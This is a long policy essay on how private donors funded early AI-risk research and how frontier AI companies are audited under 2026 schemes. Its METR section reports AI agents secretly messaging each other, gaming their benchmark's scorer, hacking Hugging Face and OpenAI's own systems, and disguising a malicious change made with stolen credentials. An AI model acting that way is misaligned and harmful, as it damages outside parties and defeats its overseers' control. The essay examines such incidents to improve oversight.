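Private actors had no legal duty to study the dangers of advanced AI, unlike Finland's nuclear operators, which must plan for their waste. The years from 2000 to 2023 are therefore a good test of whether they notice a distant risk on their own. A few did, well over a decade before governments put substantial money into the subject. But those few relied on a handful of donors, had no power over the companies building AI, and in some cases helped those companies get started.

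### Two small institutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI, the founders wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, say the institute changed direction in 2005, after its staff realised that such an AI might do great harm or even wipe people out. For several years it mostly publicised the problem. It made technical research its main work only in 2013, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

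The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) gives an insider's history. James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing, funded FHI's start through a school he had endowed at Oxford, which gave it £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. In its early years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They could not spend all their time on the risks that worried them most, because they also had to win ordinary academic grants. The European Union funded their first major project, which was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities.

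AI became FHI's main subject partly by accident. In 2009, Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

Many leading AI researchers thought such worries were misplaced. In February 2009, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence convened about 20 of them to discuss the social effects of their work. Beckstead and Ord report that the group studying long-term outcomes doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, and suggested explaining to the public why scientists were comfortable. But it favoured more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems. Beckstead and Ord objected that the group gave no arguments for its view and that no one who held the opposite view took part.

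A government that had consulted the obvious experts in 2009 would probably have heard that it had little to worry about from AI. This illustrates Hayek's point that the right experts are hard to choose. In 2012, Bostrom and a colleague asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about human-level AI. Only 29 replied, and their median estimate of the chance that it would be catastrophic for humanity was 8%. Beckstead and Ord warned that people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects.

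The two institutes deserve only some credit for foresight. MIRI started out trying to hasten AI, and FHI also studied alien civilisations and copying human brains into software, neither of which has become an urgent problem. Private money funded several unusual ideas, one of which turned out to matter a great deal. That is a good argument for funding many small projects on neglected subjects.

### From two institutes to a field

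AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated how much organisations spent trying to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI.

| Year | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million |
| 2015 | $3.3 million |
| 2016 | $6.6 million |
| 2017 (forecast) | $10.5 million |

Almost all of the 2014 funding went to FHI and MIRI. In January of that year, Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, for a reported £400 million, hundreds of times the total of that funding.

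The field grew quickly after the Future of Life Institute, a new charity in Boston, published an open letter in January 2015 calling for research on keeping AI safe. Leading researchers from Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and DeepMind signed it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, then promised $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) announced about $7 million for 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy contributed $1.2 million of that. Francesca Rossi, a grant winner who led an international association of AI researchers, said the programme filled a gap in research funding. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had programmes on AI safety.

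Open Philanthropy soon became the largest funder. Its £13.3 million grant to FHI in 2018 was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty, and FHI grew to about 40 staff. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the foundation spent about $336 million on AI safety from 2017 through the early 2020s.

AI companies also hired safety researchers, though few at first. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016, DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers and OpenAI, founded the year before, had about one, compared with seven at MIRI. For the early 2020s, the *Overview* guesses at 5 to 20 people each at DeepMind and OpenAI, and 10 to 40 at Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. At the top of those ranges, safety researchers would have made up less than 2% of the staff at DeepMind and OpenAI, but about a quarter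 at Anthropic, which was then much smaller.

Governments paid for related work in these years, but they did not treat advanced AI as a danger that needed its own budget. In an October 2016 report, the White House advised that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. The related work included a programme on making AI explain its decisions, which the American defence research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021, and a €2 million European Research Council grant to FHI to study decisions under extreme uncertainty. AI Impacts leaves general computer science of this kind out of its totals, so the totals understate the public contribution.

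Governments joined private funders in 2023. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for AI safety research over two years, although a quarter of it came from Open Philanthropy. The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, the forerunner of its AI safety institute. The three main charitable funds gave about $80 million that year, and the *Overview* values the work of company safety teams at about $32 million a year. The British announcement alone was therefore worth about as much as a year of private work, though the money was also meant to help the country build and adopt AI.

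### How the work reached policy and practice

In 2014, Britain's chief scientific adviser included a chapter by Beckstead and Ord on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, in the volume of evidence for his annual report. Beckstead and Ord asked the government to add long-term risks from AI to its horizon-scanning, the routine search for future problems. The chapter brought the subject to officials but did not commit them to anything, since the volume carried a notice that it did not represent government policy.

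FHI's staff kept talking to policymakers. They gave evidence to Parliament, and in 2021 they helped write *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's ability to withstand extreme risks. A minister praised the report in a speech, and the prime minister quoted Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* at the United Nations. These are signs that politicians were listening, but speeches don't commit a government to act. The £100 million is better evidence of commitment, though it came after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news, so the researchers can claim only part of the credit.

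Private safety research had a more direct effect on how companies train AI. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published an influential version of a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. It helps when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it:

1. The AI system produces two different responses to the same task.
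2. A person chooses the better one.
3. After many such choices, a second model learns to predict which responses people prefer.
4. Developers train the first system to produce responses that the second model rates highly.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train ChatGPT, and other companies adopted it too. The method makes models more helpful and less likely to assist with obvious harm. But it is only a partial protection because it rewards whatever people approve of, and they may rate a convincing mistake above an honest admission of ignorance.

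The field also trained experts whom governments needed once they began working on AI risk. In 2017, Allan Dafoe started a programme at FHI on how societies should govern AI, when few universities taught the subject. Junior FHI researchers took temporary posts in government departments, and in 2024 the US government's new AI safety institute hired Christiano to lead its safety work.

### A few donors

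Between 2005 and 2016, the Future of Humanity Institute got 60% of its money from the Oxford Martin School. In 2015, Elon Musk alone promised about three times what the whole field of AI risk research spent that year. Open Philanthropy later aimed to cover about half of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's budget.

AI safety funding was still highly concentrated in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gave about $30 million. The third main fund gave about $4 million, so two fortunes supplied about 95% of the three funds' total. Campos and Schiff argue that Open Philanthropy's money also spread its strategic views, which is hard to avoid when one foundation decides which organisations can grow.

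The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX showed how suddenly a donor can disappear. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. By August, the fund had given about $32 million to AI safety projects, according to the *Overview*. FTX went bankrupt in November and the fund closed. Many groups that had received money after 11 August had to return it, although some had already hired people or made plans.

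AI risk research survived the Future Fund's collapse because Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn kept giving. Governments can withdraw money too, as the United States did from the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository. But a legislature normally debates a budget before cutting it, whereas the Future Fund's grantees learned from the news that their funder was insolvent. Several independent donors would have protected them better than a single very generous donor.

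### Shared assumptions in a small community

Many early AI safety researchers knew each other, read the same websites and belonged to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Nick Beckstead, who wrote the 2014 chapter with Ord, later worked for Open Philanthropy and then ran the FTX Future Fund. Campos and Schiff cite critics who call the field a "near-monoculture". They add that few people at FHI and MIRI had a background in technical AI research.

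Some evidence suggests that this narrowness caused mistakes. In 2014, most technical safety work followed MIRI's research programme, which paid little attention to deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that produced nearly all the later progress in AI. Deep learning had already begun to win major competitions in 2012. The field had hardly any other teams that might have tried a different approach.

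The charge of monoculture was fairer in 2014 than it is now, because the field soon became more varied. In 2016, Amodei, Christiano and others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with the machine-learning systems that companies were actually building. Eric Drexler, a researcher at FHI, argued in 2019 that his colleagues thought too much about AI as a single agent with goals of its own. People in the field now disagree about basic strategy. MIRI wants to stop all AI development until someone has worked out how to control it, whereas others want to use AI to automate safety research.

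### The end of the Oxford institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was private but not independent, because it was part of a university. According to Anders Sandberg, it once took 308 emails to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In 2020, the philosophy faculty stopped FHI from hiring or raising money. Researchers left, much of a £13.3 million grant remained unspent, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

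Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its existence, and the faculty might give a different account. He does admit that FHI neglected its relations with the university and misjudged how colleagues would receive its messages. He also thinks its informal management stopped working as the institute grew.

FHI's closure did less damage than one might expect because some of its work had already moved elsewhere. Its largest team, Dafoe's programme on governing AI, had left Oxford in 2021 and become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. A government institute with a legal monopoly on the subject would have been harder to replace. Still, researchers had to spend years on administrative disputes while AI was advancing quickly.

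### Did safety research speed up AI?

Several people who worried early about AI also helped build it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's main donor, who became their first investor. Musk helped found OpenAI the same year he paid for the safety grants. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large investment round. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a safety method, also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell to millions of people.

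Open Philanthropy's defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the $30 million elsewhere, and that the grant gave the foundation a say in how the company approached safety. The first point is convincing, since OpenAI's founders and backers had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. The second is weaker because the board seat that Open Philanthropy's head received as part of the deal turned out to offer limited control. In November 2023, after he had left the board, it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

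Thiel's investment in DeepMind is more likely to have made a difference, because a young company with an unusual goal has few possible backers. Without him, another investor might have come forward a year later, or not at all.

Supporters of Anthropic and OpenAI also argue that AI would have advanced anyway, and that companies with safety-minded founders take more care than competitors such as Meta. Critics answer that those companies have done the most to speed AI up. Both could be right, since a company can be more careful than its rivals and still push all of them to move faster.

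FHI's own researchers had described this danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled teams competing to build a powerful AI first, and showed how a winner-takes-all race could push them to cut back on safety. Knowing this did not prevent the race, since each group of founders could believe that it would be safer than the others, and a single such group was enough to add another competitor. Some people in the field have changed course because of this concern. Lightcone Infrastructure, a charity that supports AI safety researchers, shut down one of its main programmes partly because it feared that the programme was helping to speed up AI.

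The people who worked on AI risk before governments joined probably brought today's AI forward somewhat, at least through DeepMind, but nobody can work out by how much. This counts against the idea that private experts who notice a danger will necessarily reduce it.

### Who pays in 2026

Private funding has grown rapidly. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The figures below come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, and many are estimates.

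| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to several large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mainly Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million |
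| Four smaller funders | Various | About $16 million | $50 million |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.8 billion, although some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other. More than half of it comes from Coefficient. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* forecasts that about $1 billion of Coefficient's AI grants will come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. The field has much more money than in 2022, but it would still be in serious trouble if the couple stopped giving.

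About 14% comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's value. OpenAI says the foundation's money for model safety will support independent testing, industry standards and basic research. That work is useful, but testers who hope for another grant may hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

Coefficient can also act much faster than Oxford did. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to agree to give $10 million towards an institute for mathematicians working on AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient says its main constraint is now staff time.

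Private funding has grown far more than the theory of public goods predicts, because a few very rich donors can pay for a whole field. Nobody knows how much safety research is needed, so the total may still be too little.

AI companies spend far more on making AI more capable than they and charities spend on making it safe. In 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 90 times what the three main charitable funds and the company safety teams together spent on safety that year. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years, or $125 billion a year. That is about 70 times what donors are likely to give to AI safety in 2026. The comparison is rough because data centres also serve customers and companies pay for some safety research themselves, but it includes the plans of only one group of companies.

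### What private research could not do

Private researchers contributed more to studying the risk than to any of the other four tasks. They identified problems, surveyed experts and kept working on the subject while many leading AI scientists dismissed it.

Charities, universities and firms also built some protections, most of them inside AI companies, but these can't yet reliably control a system smarter than its makers. MIRI judges that its own efforts have failed and that companies are on course to build such a system before there is a reliable way to control it. More hopeful researchers also consider the problem unsolved.

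Independent checking of AI models began late. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and started a research charity, whose testing team later became a separate evaluator, METR.

The researchers could not enforce anything. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of a think tank, argues that many known safety measures go unused because no one makes companies adopt them. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety charity Redwood Research, as saying that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the danger, but that companies lack the time or desire to adopt them. The think tank's head lobbies governments for a living and acknowledges the conflict of interest. But competition does give companies a reason to skip any measure that slows them down, as FHI's model predicted.

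Companies have more opportunities than private researchers to ask governments to act. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings about AI in 2023, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures cited in the essay. According to the essay's estimates, about 500 people worldwide work on the governance side of AI safety, and the United States has 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

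These organisations also could not pay for a disaster. FHI researchers came closest by proposing a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to share extremely large profits with the rest of humanity. The clause would not compensate victims if AI went badly. Even the $1.8 billion that donors may give in 2026 would cover less than 0.2% of a $1 trillion accident.

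## Outside checks on frontier AI companies

METR, an outside evaluator, spent six days inside OpenAI in the summer of 2026 investigating how the company's AI agents had hacked another firm. OpenAI invited METR, chose the dates it could examine and could remove material from its report. The White House, two American states and the European Union are trying to make outside checks more regular. Their schemes differ in who picks the checker, who pays, what the checker can see, and who can act on the result.

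### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Reports from December list SpaceX, also Musk's, in place of xAI. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers are not part of the accord.

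Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
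3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The arrangement lets an auditor take bad news directly to the board, so managers can't easily hide it. But the auditor examines the company's own controls, which can work as designed and still be too weak. The board may also find it hard to act. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days.

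The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what they agreed.

| What each company promised | Due by |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A published plan and schedule for technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
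| Minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so some auditors may sign contracts without knowing which standards they will have to apply. Nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that it sets no qualifications, no test of independence and no rules on conflicts of interest. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultant instead of a demanding evaluator. Desai is right about this gap, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter definitions.

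The AI industry accord unveiled by the White House carries no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them. The signatories did accept that laws might eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

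George Stigler's theory of regulation predicts that an industry will seek terms it can accept. People who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the largest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, received in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Greg Brockman, who signed the pact for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million. These donations are a reason not to treat the government as a neutral party to the pact, though they don't show that donors bought lenient terms, since the administration already opposed new AI rules.

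### Illinois requires audits and California certifies auditors

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law that makes large AI developers pay for a yearly independent audit. Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on such companies, and the first to require outside audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

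Illinois's audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts. It assesses the company's internal controls and judges whether the company has substantially complied with the law. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. This gives the public more information than people who live near an American nuclear plant get from the industry's own inspectors, who keep their ratings secret.

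Only the attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A company with $20 billion of yearly revenue takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. Publicity may therefore deter violations more than the fine does, especially if some of the company's customers read audit reports.

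*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes two laws that organise the supply of AI auditors in California, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI models. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The state has until 1 January 2028 to certify the first verification organisations, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026).

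The SB 813 framework is voluntary for developers, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A 2025 draft would have given developers with a certificate a defence against some civil lawsuits, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. McNerney's office does not mention any such reward in its summary of the final law. Without one, careless companies have less reason to volunteer than careful ones.

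In April, Virginia enacted a law similar to SB 813, though McNerney's office also calls SB 813 the first of its kind in the nation. Under the Virginia law, a state agency licenses organisations to check whether AI systems follow best practice for preventing injury and property damage, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026).

The California and Illinois laws may be more useful together than apart. Illinois requires expert, independent auditors starting on the date of California's deadline for certifying some. A company could show Illinois that its auditor is qualified by choosing one from California's list.

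Compliance is different from safety, though. A California State Assembly staff analysis of an earlier draft of SB 813 distinguished audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". Illinois requires compliance audits, so a developer might pass by writing an undemanding safety plan and following it.

### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act gives the strongest powers to a public body, the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints. For these evaluations, it can require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can make the provider reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

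The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can incur it just by refusing access. For the company with $20 billion of revenue, that is $600 million, 200 times the highest penalty in Illinois. Stan reports that in June the EU appointed 60 independent experts. The Act provides for a scientific panel of this kind to advise the Commission and alert it when a model seems dangerous.

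Under this arrangement, the company neither chooses nor pays the checker, and the checker's employer can act on the result. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could build a dangerous model, use it only in its own laboratory and argue that the Commission has no authority over it. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and one could argue that this includes an agent breaking into somebody else's computers, but the courts would have to decide.

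Strong powers also work only if officials are willing to use them. NASA had a limited right to see data from Boeing's simulator training but did not use that right. The Commission will have to understand models that change every few months. It will also be under pressure not to use its most severe measure, because doing so would take a popular product away from European businesses.

### Government institutes that test models

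Britain and the United States each have a testing institute. Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce set up in 2023. By 2025, it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the federal standards agency. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024.

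Taxpayers fund the British and American AI safety institutes, and officials choose what to test, but the institutes have worked mainly through voluntary agreements with AI companies. In 2024, they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The British institute can publish a worrying result or warn ministers, but it can't block a release.

In the United States, Trump signed an order in June 2026 on government review of powerful models before their public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final version allows 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), which quotes a consultant who attributes the delay in signing to industry pushback. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House's process was still voluntary in September. Thirty days is short,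 given that METR needed 28 days, from agreement to publication, to answer seven questions about one incident.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework because there is no agreed way to measure the dangers it covers, such as AI systems that improve themselves or escape control. The framework would have CAISI develop the methods later, with the firms it will measure. It also uses the term "severe risk" without defining it.

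Both institutes depend on specialists who could earn far more at an AI company, and governments often get such people on loan. Under a 1970 American law, for example, a university or a qualifying non-profit can lend staff to a federal agency for up to four years and keep paying part of their salary. This brings in expertise quickly, but the agency loses it when the loan ends. Permanent staff move on too. Christiano, who once led safety work at the American institute, recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the British institute's chief scientist, now runs the charity-funded research organisation Resolution. Finland's nuclear regulator, by contrast, could spend more than two decades learning about one repository.

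The table compares the arrangements, with the states' different approaches on separate rows.

| | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Access | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to | The company's board |
| Illinois audits | The company, within the law's conditions | The company | Enough to judge compliance | The attorney general, with fines of up to $3 million |
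| California's certified verifiers | The company, from those the state has certified | Probably the company | By agreement | The company, since the scheme is voluntary |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Taxpayers | Documents, the model and its code | The Commission, with large fines or removal from the market |
| British and American institutes | The government | Taxpayers | Mostly by agreement | Neither institute on its own |

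### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The fullest outside check so far began with a test that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, which means many agents had an impossible task.

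OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They organised large projects to fool the program that would score them. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

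METR had already called on companies to log such incidents and let independent investigators examine the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI agreed to an inquiry on 29 July. Two METR staff and a researcher from the charity Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices for what was meant to be two days.

#### What the investigators could see

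OpenAI first gave METR's team about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that selects the evidence can shape an inquiry's conclusion without deliberately hiding anything. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts.

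METR then tested whether the set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other outside checkers could copy this method to measure completeness instead of relying only on trust in the company.

The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not run the internal research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves.

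#### What was out of bounds

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The inquiry also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, or the company's plans to fix it.

Basu notes a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. METR was investigating what the agents did in early July, so it could hardly have discovered this. It could explain the agents' conduct but not judge whether managers should have prevented it.

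OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the inquiry. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. One noted removal concerns how the main model was trained and used, which an outsider would want to know.

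#### The $400,000 in credits

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It needed the models to get through the transcripts, many of which ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only two million tokens, they would contain about two billion words, which would take one person more than 70 years to read full time.

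The credits were less of a temptation than a fee would have been, because METR could not pay salaries with them and gained nothing from using more. A bigger problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading, had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary did not make the deception clear. METR saw no sign that the model lied on purpose but could not rule it out.

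Using a rival company's model to read the transcripts might have made the review more independent. But OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process confidential material, and it would probably refuse unless a law or a trusted intermediary protected that material.

METR worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this concern affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An evaluator that depends on companies' invitations faces this pressure even if it refuses fees.

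The inquiry was still valuable because it revealed how the agents cooperated and hid what they were doing, in far more detail than outsiders would otherwise have had. OpenAI deserves credit for widening the access when METR asked. But the inquiry can't serve as a model for companies with something worse to hide. Two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, made this point in an article covered by Common Dreams. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony after serious AI incidents and bring in experts such as METR. It would be modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes but has no power to regulate airlines, so its investigators don't have to defend rules they wrote themselves.

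### When the audited company pays

METR says it takes no funding from frontier companies, so it depends on donors, as does much of AI safety research. Auditors hired under the accord and the Illinois law will depend on fees from the companies they audit.

Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for ten years. If an honest, critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the auditor an expected $3 million. If a soft report has a 5% chance of leading to a scandal that costs the auditor $20 million, its expected cost is $1 million. The auditor is therefore $2 million better off going easy on the client, even if nobody offers a bribe. If someone other than the client assigned the auditor, the $3 million cost of honesty would disappear and the honest report would be more profitable.

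There is good experimental evidence from another industry that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) that auditors reported 7% of factories as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone re-measure a sample of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

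Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to re-measure than AI risk, because a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, while nobody can take a second reading of the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to design.

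*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a system close to Gujarat's. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies to fund the work, and assign an auditor to each audit.

Each part deals with a different weakness. Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors, but a competent one still has a reason to be lenient, because it wants its contract renewed. Pooled fees stop the company from paying its auditor directly, but a company that can pick its auditor will pick a lenient one, which neutral assignment prevents. None of these measures guarantees auditors access to the information they need, so the clearinghouse would also need rules about what a company must show its auditor.

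The fees would be voluntary, which is the proposal's main flaw. The company most worried about a strict auditor has the most reason to stay out, unless customers, insurers or a law such as Illinois's push it to join. A mandatory fee would solve this, but Congress would have to impose it.

A clearinghouse would also give the government influence over who audits whom. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in their view, left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure. A federal clearinghouse might face the same pressure. According to Curi, some White House officials and AI executives already think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies, and critics have singled out people at METR for ties to the effective altruism movement. Some of these concerns are reasonable. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging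 Face attack is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation after the inquiry ended. But an administration could also use such concerns to exclude evaluators whose findings it dislikes.

Evaluators with no ties to the AI companies will be hard to find, because few people outside those companies know how to test frontier models. Large contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI systems, but its own head of AI told Curi that many evaluations mainly measure performance and omit dangers such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models. AI companies would then be revealing secrets to direct competitors, which nuclear operators were not doing when they began to inspect one another.

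### How much to leave to private governance

People who accept all these facts still disagree about what governments should do.

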